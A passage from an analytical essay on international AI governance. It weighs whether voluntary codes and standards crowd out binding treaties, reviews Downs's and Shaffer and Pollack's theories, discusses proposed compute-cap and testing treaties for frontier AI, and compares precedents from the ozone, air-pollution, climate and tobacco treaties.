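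The AI Act may be an example of this crowding out. At Seoul, companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of models with "systemic risks" to assess and reduce those risks. But CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* points out that providers still assess themselves, against thresholds of acceptable risk that they choose, and that independent evaluation is not compulsory. According to CeSIA, Europe is stricter about pressure cookers and bags of cement, which need third-party certification before anyone can sell them there.

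An incrementalist can count this as a success because something companies once did voluntarily is now a legal duty, while a critic can reply that self-chosen thresholds now have the authority of law. Both descriptions are accurate, so the case for crowding out depends on whether legislators would have written something stricter without a voluntary practice to copy. The Seoul pledges can't have shaped the statute, since EU legislators had agreed on its text before that summit, but the pledges could have influenced the later code of practice. The Act's drafters may also have left the thresholds open because nobody knew where to set them.

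Evidence of lock-in would be clearer if a regulator tried to tighten a rule with a numerical limit and companies defeated it by arguing that they had already invested in complying with the weaker standard. If they won by arguing that the limit had no scientific basis, the early standard would not have caused the defeat.

### Officials' time

Csernatoni warned in 2024 about overlap and overcrowding among AI initiatives, and the number of meetings has not fallen since. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers several gatherings in the summer of 2026, including the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva and one hosted by France. Each meeting takes time from ministers and from the few officials who understand advanced AI.

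But extra staff time helps a treaty only if a shortage of it is holding the treaty back. Suppose a foreign ministry has six AI specialists, two of whom spend the year on shared evaluation methods. Moving those two to treaty work helps if the other four are overloaded with drafts, but not if the talks are stuck because Washington rejects global governance. The specialists must also be suited to treaty work. An engineer who negotiates audit clauses at ISO probably wouldn't otherwise be designing arms inspections, whereas someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities might be. The time argument is therefore weakest for management standards and strongest for shared evaluations, which are the convergence work closest to security.

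One proposed remedy is to split the summits into two tracks, one for the governance of frontier AI and one for the opportunities of advanced AI. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes up this suggestion. The split would protect space on the agenda, but ministries would still have to staff both tracks.

The treaty campaigners' experience suggests that a crowded calendar can also help them. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* held six workshops in five countries in six months and dealt with diplomats from more than 20 countries. They held several of these events alongside meetings that governments had called for other reasons, including the New Delhi summit and a session of the UN General Assembly. Without those meetings, the campaigners would have had to bring the diplomats together themselves. Convincing evidence of crowding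 out would be a government declining to join treaty talks because its specialists were busy elsewhere, or talks speeding up after a summit was cancelled.

### Easy subjects first

Making AI rules compatible means finding things that companies and allied governments can agree on, such as vocabulary, documentation and protecting children. They are less likely to agree on a cap that would stop a company's next model. According to Brookings, commitments at the French-hosted summit included measures against AI-generated child abuse material and a move away from isolated national regulations toward a "harmonized, interoperable framework among advanced economies". Discussions there also covered incident sharing, so the agenda wasn't limited to subjects on which everybody already agreed. But a country with unusually strict rules might reasonably worry that harmonising would mean loosening them.

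Critics also fear agenda drift, a gradual change in what a diplomatic process is about. Kraus (2025) found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" didn't appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity. At the Paris summit earlier that year, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised", and organisations presented their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Investment filled the main programme, including €109 billion of private money for AI in France, but crosswalks had little to do with this shift.

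Agreement on easy questions crowds out binding security obligations only if it uses up something the hard questions need, perhaps officials' time or bargaining power. Otherwise, the hard questions remain unsettled but are no worse off. Suppose a country values having its AI tests recognised abroad more than it minds admitting inspectors to its data centres. It would accept the two together but refuse inspections alone. If its partners grant recognition first, as a routine trade matter, they give away what they could have traded for inspections. They could threaten to withdraw recognition later, but their own companies might by then depend on it.

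This argument would apply most to mutual recognition, because recognition is valuable to exporters and one side can withhold it. A crosswalk gives nobody leverage, since anyone can download it. If governments were losing leverage in this way, one would expect to see security officials asking for inspections in exchange for market access that trade officials had already conceded.

Advocates of strict limits face a similar problem. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". One of its examples is keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI, which the United States and China have already agreed to do. A treaty made up of such items would be legally binding but would require states to change little.

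### Soft law against hard law

All five arguments assume that weak rules (soft law) and strong ones (hard law) compete. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack 2010) describes an earlier literature that mostly treated the two either as alternatives, each suited to different problems, or as complements, with soft law preparing the way for hard law or filling in its details. The paper adds that they can also be antagonists, when states unhappy with an existing rule deliberately promote another to undermine it.

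They treat "hard" as a matter of degree that depends on legal obligation, precision and the powers of a third party, much like Bodansky and Diringer's senses of "binding". Whether states use hard and soft law against each other depends mainly on whether they disagree over who gains and who bears the burden (distributive conflict), and whether several regimes overlap, so that a state that is losing in one forum can try another.

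| | Little distributive conflict | Much distributive conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated regime | Hard and soft law support each other | States have a motive to undermine rules but few openings |
| Several overlapping regimes | Mutual support is possible but coordination is difficult | States are likely to use hard and soft law against each other |

AI governance has overlapping regimes, but the amount of distributive conflict depends on the subject. Two countries aligning their audit paperwork have little to fight over. Washington and Beijing would have much more at stake in negotiating a cap on development, because its terms could preserve the leader's advantage or erase it. The theory therefore gives a second reason, besides Downs's, not to infer much from the early harmony of convergence work.

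Shaffer and Pollack's main example is a dispute over genetically modified food. The European Union, under pressure from binding trade rules, promoted softer principles in other international bodies, hoping to change how trade judges read those rules. In *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security*, Shaffer and Pollack (2011) find the same conflict between hard and soft law in disputes over the legality of nuclear weapons and of humanitarian intervention. In those disputes, soft-law pronouncements undermined long-standing hard law and made the basic norms less clear.

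These cases are an imperfect guide to AI, which has no binding security obligation to undermine. The crowding-out thesis is about preventing one from forming. The closest parallel in the 2010 article is the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious environmental damage. The principle had appeared in UN declarations and might have grown into binding law, but the United States opposed it in trade disputes, and WTO panels declined to say whether it had become binding. Shaffer and Pollack think this arguably held the principle back, which would mean that hard trade law obstructed soft law, the reverse of the crowding-out thesis. A binding trade agreement on AI might therefore be a more serious threat to later safety rules than voluntary pledges are, although WTO members' freedom to protect essential security interests would limit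 the damage.

Antagonism can also end in a treaty. The EU and its allies answered trade rules on cultural goods with a non-binding UNESCO declaration in 2001 and followed it with a binding convention in 2005. The convention's dispute procedure was weak, offering only voluntary conciliation.

Shaffer and Pollack also identify a problem for incrementalists. Soft law is supposed to let officials share information and change their minds because little is at stake. Once states expect somebody to use a soft rule in a hard-law dispute, they bargain over it strategically, and much of that advantage disappears. Bodansky and Diringer's advice to declare that a binding framework is the goal could have the same effect. Scientists from rival countries may speak quite freely about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but they will probably speak less freely, and bring lawyers, if they know a high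 score could one day stop their country's next training run.

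## The case for starting with a small and strict agreement

A few willing states can adopt strict rules, enforce them among themselves and admit others later, rather than begin with weak rules and hope that stricter ones follow. Downs calls this the sequential approach, and in 1998 he compared its record with that of the transformational approach.

Downs's case for starting small is largely about delay. If France and Germany had settled for a weak agreement until Britain was comfortable with European integration, they would have gone without deeper integration for as long as that took. They went ahead instead, and Britain joined in 1973. Downs complains that advocates of broad agreements almost never account for this delay. Starting small is also quite normal. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, which Downs co-wrote and published the same year, observes that many international organisations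 begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want.

### Two ways to build an agreement

Downs identifies four design rules in writings that favour the transformational approach. Nearly every state should belong, perhaps especially those with little interest in cooperating, since their views most need changing. The first duties should be soft, with few targets or deadlines. Decisions should require close to unanimity. Members should handle non-compliance through negotiation, not coercion, and some advocates would even replace the word "non-compliance" with "implementation". Soft duties, vetoes and the absence of penalties all help persuade reluctant states to join.

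Most convergence work on AI fits this description fairly well. International standards committees are open to almost any country, decide by consensus and can't punish anyone. The Asia-Pacific accreditation arrangement is an exception because it can suspend members, but they joined to get their certificates accepted abroad.

An example with invented numbers shows what a veto can cost. Five countries pollute equally, and the most each would accept is a cut of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 5 percent respectively. If all five must agree on one figure, each cuts 5 percent, and together they remove a quarter of one country's pollution. If the three most willing countries sign alone at 30 percent each, they remove 90 percent of one country's pollution. The broad agreement would have to deepen to 18 percent per country to catch up, and the least willing country can block every step. (This assumes that the three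 don't mind the other two doing nothing. Real governments often do mind.)

So the comparison depends on what might change the reluctant country's mind. Transformationalists expect discussion and shared information to change it. Downs doubts this, because information about a problem eventually reaches non-members too, and because many long negotiations, such as those over Cyprus, have changed nobody's preferences. He thinks prices and technology matter more. The United States could lead on protecting the ozone layer partly because its chemical companies had developed substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Reconnaissance satellites helped arms control by replacing some intrusive inspections. If he is right, the members of a strict agreement lose little by leaving a reluctant state out until its circumstances change. For AI, a cheap way to check how a data centre is using its chips might bring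 in more countries than years of dialogue.

### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs and two colleagues read 50 multilateral environmental agreements, all in force and signed by the United States, to see whether governments value enforcement.

| What the text provides if a member breaks the rules | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only non-binding arbitration | 35 |
| Something too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action" | 5 |
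| A specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines or domestic enforcement | 10 |

Enforcement is therefore uncommon, and Downs accepts that most agreements need little of it, but he argues that it appears where states have promised to change a lot. The team scored each agreement on its depth and the strength of its enforcement. They estimated depth by comparing members' behaviour at signing with recent published accounts of the agreement's effects. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match, so each score statistically accounts for about 55 percent (0.74 squared) of the variation in the other.

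This doesn't show that adding penalties to a shallow agreement would make it deeper. In Downs's theory, depth mainly creates the need for penalties, because a more demanding promise is more tempting to break and states won't make it unless others face penalties for cheating. He cites the Uruguay Round of trade talks, in which governments cut many trade barriers and also removed the losing side's power to veto a ruling. On his reading of the negotiating history, there would have been no deal without the stronger enforcement. Incrementalists cite the same trade system as an institution that earned trust over time. Both accounts could be true, but decades of practice evidently hadn't made governments willing to make deeper commitments on trust alone.

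The team then compared the two approaches. Of the 50 agreements, 14 had followed all four transformational rules when states signed them, and seven had started small with much stronger enforcement. The median sequential agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. A significant difference in depth remained after the team controlled for the number of members. Membership of the sequential agreements had also grown by 308 percent on average, which Downs takes as evidence that strict rules written by a few founders don't deter other states from joining.

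The depth score is a serious weakness in using these numbers to support starting small with AI, and Downs himself calls it "admittedly crude". It is calculated as if, without the agreement, states would have kept doing what they were doing when they signed. If a cheap substitute later lets members cut pollution by 40 percent, the whole cut is credited to the agreement. Downs also argues that new technology is a major reason governments change their policies, so this problem is worse if he is right than if his opponents are.

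The growth figure is less impressive than it looks. An agreement with five founders needs only about 20 members to have grown by 308 percent, while one that starts with 100 would need 408, which is more than the number of countries. With only seven cases, one success could also dominate the average. Six agreements that grew by 60 percent and one that grew by about 1,800 percent would produce the same figure.

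The biggest difficulty in comparing strict and loose agreements is that governments chose which kind to make. A few states tend to form a strict club when they already want to solve a problem, and they might have made progress under a looser treaty too. States may also accept penalties more readily on easy problems, where they never expect to face them. Strict agreements could instead look less effective than they are, if states insist on penalties only when the temptation to cheat is strong. Controlling for the number of members does not correct for any of these biases.

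The sample also contains only agreements in force, so strict proposals that collapsed during negotiations and produced no agreement don't count against the sequential approach. A diplomat choosing between a strict AI treaty and a soft one would need to know how often that happens. The comparison is decent evidence that soft, inclusive agreements often stay shallow, but much weaker evidence that a strict agreement would have done better on the same problem.

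### Whether strict terms keep countries away

The usual objection to strict agreements is that few states will join them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this objection on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and looked for features of the text associated with more or fewer ratifications. They controlled for how long each treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it dealt with a shared global resource.

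| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance available to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

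Countries seem to avoid treaties with numerical targets, but not those with monitoring or penalties. This is encouraging for expanding an enforced agreement, but less so for AI, because the limit that outsiders can most easily check is a numerical cap on computing power. Assistance for developing countries might make up for this. The ozone protocol combined such assistance with numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement. Bernauer and colleagues' model predicts 145 ratifications for a treaty with those features, and the protocol had 164.

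Bernauer and colleagues found that enforcement clauses don't much affect who ratifies a finished treaty, but their study can't show whether insisting on real enforcement would have stopped negotiators from finishing one. They recorded only whether a treaty had monitoring and enforcement provisions, and they can't rule out that most of these are nominal. A government has no reason to avoid a treaty over a penalty it never expects anyone to impose. Negotiators may also have weakened their texts beforehand to attract members, and the hardest problems may never have produced a treaty.

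For AI, which countries join matters more than how many. *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Scarpa, 2023) stresses getting key players to ratify early and reports that regional agreements achieve higher participation than global ones. Both points suit a strategy of starting small, although the two key players in AI don't share a region.

### When the missing states are the dangerous ones

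Downs says the sequential approach requires the small agreement to bring substantial benefits while it is still small. He thought the land mine treaty met this condition even though Russia, China, India and Pakistan refused to sign. More than a hundred states were ready to sign in 1997, and many of those in Asia and Africa had serious land mine problems. By contrast, a ban on missile defence research agreed only among developing countries would change hardly anything. Downs warns that a security agreement without the recalcitrant states may accomplish "next to nothing". For such agreements, he would consider either including every state or initially leaving out no more than a handful of difficult ones.

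In the pollution example, every country's cut helped by the same amount. The danger from advanced AI is probably much more concentrated. Suppose two leading countries each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, three others each have a 1 percent chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.8² × 0.99³ ≈ 38 percent.

If the three minor countries sign a perfect ban and keep it, the risk falls to 36 percent. If the two leaders sign and the minor countries stay out, it falls to about 3 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the 3 percent wouldn't last, because the minor countries would gradually catch up. Admitting them later would still matter, to keep the risk low after the two leaders had brought it down.

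An agreement without the United States or China would therefore have to work mainly by influencing them. Members could refuse to let companies sell untested models in their markets. Members with companies in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold those companies' products. Members could also try out inspections on their own data centres, which would help a later treaty whoever signed it. These steps have some value, but they amount to lobbying the two countries whose restraint is needed. An agreement that included only one of the two would leave that country holding back while its main rival raced, which is its worst outcome in the restraint game.

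So the smallest AI agreement likely to reduce the risk directly has two members, and they may be among the least willing states in the world. In Downs's model, the founders already want strict rules, but the founders of an AI agreement would have to be the states with the most capable AI developers, whether they wanted them or not. His seven successes are little help in working out how to get Washington and Beijing to sign. They are more relevant to whether other countries would later join a strict agreement that two great powers had written.

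### Two draft agreements for AI

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals made since 2023 and recommend what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. They say its members would need to include the United States and China, and they think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising ways to attract others. Under one proposal they review, members would restrict trade in AI products with states that lack a certificate of compliance. Staying out would become more expensive as more states joined, which is roughly the incentive a sequential strategy needs.

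The treaty is conditional because a pause depends on what testers find. It would regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would set that threshold. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Public testers would examine each regulated model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused. Ideally, military models would fall under the same rules. Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international project, whereas Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a joint international laboratory build the riskier systems.

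The agreement then depends on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testers can't yet certify a model as safe. They partly address this by placing the burden of proof on the developer. It would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable, so an inconclusive result should count against it.

Deciding whose tests count is harder. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models built in its own country, and Scholefield and colleagues conclude that the institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results. The strict treaty would then rely on mutual recognition, a standard tool of convergence, even though governments have an unusually strong motive to distort the results. An American institute would decide whether an American company had to stop, and the Chinese government would have to trust that decision. Scholefield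 and colleagues suggest that an international inspectorate might reduce suspicion. Its inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but that wouldn't settle a disagreement about how dangerous a model is.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, avoids that problem by assuming a cap on training compute that applies from the first day, whatever any test finds. Finke also assumes that the members are the NATO countries and China, and that they press some less capable states outside the agreement to join. A cap is simpler to check than a judgement about risk, but Finke points out that it wouldn't stop progress, because algorithms and data keep improving. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, for example, then after five years a developer could do under a fixed cap what would originally have taken 32 times as much compute. Members would therefore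 have to lower the cap over time to hold capabilities steady.

Finke is mainly interested in how such a cap would end. None of the past agreements in the paper's survey, which range from the naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, sets out specific conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. Most explain how an unhappy member can leave. Writing a good test for when AI development has become safe enough to resume is difficult. A period without AI accidents would be an unreliable test, because somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident, and a good record with capped systems is weak evidence that uncapped ones are safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be a more accurate guide, but nobody has yet agreed on how much progress is enough.

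Finke therefore postpones the question. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for loosening the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society, and the member states would then have to accept them. If the states couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The limits come first and the terms for relaxing them come later, which reverses the order of a framework convention such as the one on ozone. Finke chooses this order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

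A member that wanted to end the cap could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the five-year term. Finke notes that companies confident that the cap would expire could use the wait to prepare for a burst of development. Five years is also far longer than a pause could be sustained in Gan's illustrative model, which was about a year and a half.

Members could also withdraw early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, so that much notice should let members respond before the outsider overtakes them. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out. That seems sensible, because the clause would also give the leading member a lawful way to start racing again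 after four months.

Scholefield and colleagues list no exit clause among their provisions. Under the general law of treaties, a state can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Their version could therefore be harder to leave, and states would probably be less willing to sign it. Finke argues that a government with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules.

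Both drafts are much stricter with developers than with governments that let developers break the rules. Scholefield and colleagues make each state responsible for enforcing the treaty but name no penalty for a state that doesn't. Finke assumes a pessimistic case in which members can't shut down one another's chips, and expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The threat that the other side would resume racing would also help. But the deepest agreements in Downs's sample had the strongest enforcement provisions, which suggests that governments asked to give up this much would want penalties in the treaty before they signed.

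## What followed framework conventions and voluntary codes

The ozone treaty is the incrementalists' favourite example of a weak agreement that led to strict rules. Agreements that stayed weak are easier to forget. To test the claim fairly, one has to follow several conventions and voluntary codes from their adoption, check whether stricter rules came next, and assess whether the weak agreement helped produce them.

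### How long the second step took

A framework convention usually obliges its members to take "appropriate measures" and sets up a regular meeting, the conference of the parties. It takes effect once enough states have ratified it. Kummer Peiry (2021), in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*, writes that the conference usually then decides to open talks on a protocol. After diplomats negotiate the text, the protocol must also be ratified by enough states before it takes effect.

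| Subject | Convention | Later agreement | Later agreement in force | Time from convention to later agreement in force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 13 Nov 1979 | Sulphur protocol, 8 July 1985 | 2 Sept 1987 | 7 years 10 months | Most members reported meeting the 30% target by 1993 |
| Ozone | 22 March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 Sept 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 3 years 9 months | 99% of production of the chemicals had stopped by 2018 |
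| Climate | 9 May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 11 Dec 1997 | 16 Feb 2005 | 12 years 9 months | Global emissions kept rising |
| Climate | 9 May 1992 | Paris Agreement, 12 Dec 2015 | 4 Nov 2016 | 24 years 6 months | States set their own targets; effect hard to isolate |
| Biodiversity | 5 June 1992 | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, 29 Jan 2000 | 11 Sept 2003 | 11 years 3 months | No measured effect; the harm was hypothetical |
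| Tobacco | 21 May 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade, 12 Nov 2012 | 25 Sept 2018 | 15 years 4 months | No good estimate yet |

The ozone figure, by far the most impressive result in the table, comes from *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Villalobos and Maas measure from one agreement's entry into force to the next's, which gives ozone a gap of only about three months. This understates the delay, because the ozone convention was itself slow to take effect. Binding ozone controls took effect almost four years after governments adopted the convention.

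Bringing an agreement into force sometimes took longer than negotiating it. Governments agreed on the sulphur protocol 5 years and 8 months after its parent convention, and on Kyoto 5 years and 7 months after its own. The sulphur protocol then took a little over two years to come into force, while Kyoto took more than seven. Paris came into force in only 11 months, but it let each country choose its own target.

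If governments adopted a framework convention on AI at the end of 2026, a protocol to it would take effect in about September 2030 at the pace of the ozone protocol, October 2034 at the pace of the sulphur protocol, and September 2039 at the pace of the Kyoto Protocol. Diplomats would have a protocol to sign in 2029, the year of Plan A's deal, only if they matched the ozone pace. These dates don't include the time needed to draft the convention itself, which took from 1981 to 1985 for ozone.

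Tobacco is a partial exception because the convention itself contained some firm duties, such as health warnings covering at least 30 percent of a cigarette packet. The convention resembles the hybrid treaty that Villalobos and Maas want for AI. The 15 years in the table refer to smuggling controls, and other duties applied much sooner.

### Sulphur cuts that states had already chosen

The *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1979) took effect in March 1983, according to ECOLEX. At its first session, the convention's executive body recognised that sulphur emissions had to fall. A conference in Munich then asked the body to adopt a specific agreement, and the convention's monitoring network calculated how much pollution crossed each border. In this case the convention's own institutions produced the protocol, much as incrementalists would expect.

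It is harder to tell how much the protocol added. The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985) requires each member to cut sulphur to at least 30 percent below its 1980 level by 1993. The preamble notes that a number of states had already decided to make this cut. It also acknowledges that some members of the convention would not sign, and neither Britain nor the United States did.

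The 1980 baseline made the target easier for countries that had already begun cutting emissions. A country that emitted 100 units in 1980 and 80 when it signed in 1985 had to reach 70, a further cut of only 12.5 percent. Members could also cut the pollution crossing their borders instead of their total emissions, so a large country could comply by cleaning up the plants nearest its neighbours.

The protocol may still have made governments less likely to abandon their plans, and it made them report emissions every year. Most members met the target, but this is weak evidence that the protocol required more than they would have done anyway, because several had chosen the target beforehand.

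### Whether the ozone convention caused the ozone protocol

Accounts of ozone diplomacy usually say that governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and in 1987 to act on it. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that many people were disappointed by the lack of controls in the 1985 agreement, and that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole spurred governments to reach the 1987 agreement in Montreal.

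Governments had been trying to agree on controls all along. The convention and the later protocol came out of a single negotiation, and the convention was the easier part and was finished first. The conference records in the UN Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) show that a working group was already drafting a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. The group hadn't finished, so the Vienna conference asked for the work to continue, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a further conference "if possible in 1987".

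The convention was also not yet in force when governments adopted the protocol. UNEP's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* dates its entry into force to 22 September 1988. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1987) dates the protocol's signing in Montreal to 16 September 1987, a year earlier. The conference of the parties had never met, so it couldn't have proposed the protocol, and governments couldn't have learned to trust the convention's institutions by watching them work.

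The Vienna meeting gave the negotiators a mandate, a target date and some shared preparatory work on costs, which an incrementalist can fairly count as help. But a UN resolution might have provided the same things without a treaty.

American interests explain a good deal more. The United States had banned CFCs in aerosols, and Kummer Peiry says it then pushed for international controls so that its companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, adds that the manufacturer DuPont and the industry's lobby group joined the call during the negotiations. They expected strict rules at home anyway and wanted competitors to face them too. Companies developing replacement chemicals also stood to gain customers abroad. Here, companies wanting their rivals bound helped to produce a limit that went well beyond existing practice.

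Comparing two chemicals under the Montreal Protocol separates the effect of institutions from that of economic interests better than the chronology does. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, compares the phase-out of CFCs with that of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages the ozone layer. Both chemicals came under the same secretariat and voting rules, but the protocol eliminated almost 95 percent of CFC use while the methyl bromide phase-out fell behind. Gareau attributes the success with CFCs largely to the economic opportunities it offered their producers. The chemicals differ in other ways, and governments added methyl bromide later, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of economic interests. It does show that having a well-designed treaty already in place wasn't enough to keep the methyl bromide phase-out from falling behind.

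### The same sequence applied to climate

According to Bodansky and Diringer, governments deliberately followed the ozone model in 1995 when they opened talks on binding targets at the first conference of the parties to the climate convention. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol two years later. Countries that stayed in the protocol mostly met their first targets, some by buying credits, but the United States never joined and large developing countries had no targets.

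Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) explains the difference mainly by what each treaty seemed to offer the United States. Three quantities make the argument easier to follow: c is what a country pays to make the required cut, b is what it gains from its own cut alone, and B is what it gains if every member cuts.

- If b > c, the country should cut whatever the others do.
- If b < c < B, it wants everyone to cut but would rather leave the cutting to others. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is where a binding treaty is most useful.
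- If B < c, it should stay out even if joining would guarantee that everyone else complied.

According to estimates that were influential in Washington, the United States would have gained from making the Montreal Protocol's ozone cuts even if no other country had made them. For Kyoto, influential estimates put the cost to the United States above the benefit it would get even if all parties made their cuts. The Senate approved Montreal unanimously and voted 95 to 0 against the kind of climate treaty that Kyoto became.

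Neither the ozone treaty nor Kyoto was a straightforward Prisoner's Dilemma for the most important government involved, which makes them hard to use as precedents for AI. A cap on AI development would be one if Washington and Beijing each see it as they do in the restraint game, where a government loses more than it gains by capping its own development alone, but both gain if both do (b < c < B). The United States had reason to make its own ozone cuts without a treaty, so the ozone case can't show that a weak convention can mature into a treaty that solves this problem, and Kyoto can't show that it's impossible.

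Sunstein doesn't vouch for the estimates and thinks a better-designed climate agreement would be in the world's interest. He also sets aside whether Kyoto was worth having as a first step, which is what an incrementalist would want to know. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how much broader the problem is than ozone depletion. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, for a limited set of uses. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests, and no single group of producers could replace them all.

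The United States used almost half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, so its move away from them dealt with a large part of the problem at once. By 2006 it produced about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and China's share was growing fast.

Montreal's members also banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that hadn't joined, so producers in those countries lost much of their market. Kyoto had no such ban. Montreal also offered poorer countries money. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that ending ozone depletion was such a good bargain for rich countries that they could pay developing ones not to build the industry. The likely victims of climate change, by contrast, are relatively poor and can't pay wealthy emitters to stop.

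The ozone problem looks easier to solve in hindsight than it did at the time. DeSombre points out that when the talks began, nobody had seen the chemicals damage the ozone layer, no ready substitute existed, and any replacement seemed likely to be costly. American rules pushed companies to look for substitutes, and the change cost far less than many people had predicted. Regulation therefore created some of the favourable conditions that later seemed to explain its success. The equivalent for AI would be a leading developer with a safer design to sell in place of the restricted one, though it might not have such a design until a government gave it a reason to look.

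### Tightening the rules without starting again

The Montreal Protocol at first required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Members later changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, without negotiating a new treaty or waiting for national parliaments to approve it.

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol through its adjustment procedure. Two-thirds of the members can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new schedule binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. At first, the two-thirds also had to account for at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest users considerable power to block changes. In 1990 governments replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

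Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. DeSombre's figures for September 1999 show how much slower that is:

| Agreement | Members | Share of Montreal's members |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 170 | 100% |
| London amendments, 1990 | 136 | 80% |
| Copenhagen amendments, 1992 | 99 | 58% |
| Montreal amendments, 1997 | 24 | 14% |

Amendments can still extend a treaty substantially. IISD (2019) reports that the Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019 after 65 countries had ratified it. The amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases after companies had adopted them as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

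The Kyoto Protocol had no equivalent adjustment procedure for its targets. In December 2012 its members adopted an amendment setting new targets for 2013 to 2020, but each country had to ratify it. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

An AI treaty would need something like the ozone procedure, because a fixed cap on computing power allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. But the United States and China would face a hard choice. They could let other members vote to slow down their laboratories, or they could keep a veto and accept that either country could block tighter rules. The ozone states accepted majority voting on chemicals whose leading producers were already developing substitutes.

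### Susskind's objection and the reply

Lawrence Susskind, who teaches negotiation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the convention-protocol approach in his 1994 book *Environmental Diplomacy*. He argued that it is slow and that seeking broad support weakens the text to what reluctant governments will accept. Governments can also take credit for signing a convention before they have agreed to do anything specific.

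The record mostly supports him on speed. Apart from ozone, the delays in the table range from nearly eight years to more than 24. The texts support him too. The Vienna Convention obliges members to take "appropriate measures" without defining them, even though half the delegates' work had been on a protocol that would have defined them.

DeSombre gives the incrementalist reply, arguing that starting with a convention produced a stronger agreement, and sooner, than waiting until governments could agree on serious cuts would have. That is plausible, but she compares an early, weak start with a late one. A critic would compare it with starting just as early and refusing to sign until the text contained cuts. In the ozone case, that would have meant the same working group continuing for another two years, so signing the convention separately probably did little harm or good.

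On climate, critics such as Susskind argue that the two-step process wastes years, while incrementalists such as Bodansky and Diringer blame haste. The dates don't support either account, because Kyoto took almost exactly as long to negotiate as the sulphur protocol. Sunstein's explanation is that American officials thought Kyoto was a bad deal, which doesn't depend on the pace of negotiation. A slower process would have helped only if it had changed that judgement or produced different terms.

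The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country by letting each set its own target. Even with that freedom, the United States formally left in January 2026, according to the environmental law article *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

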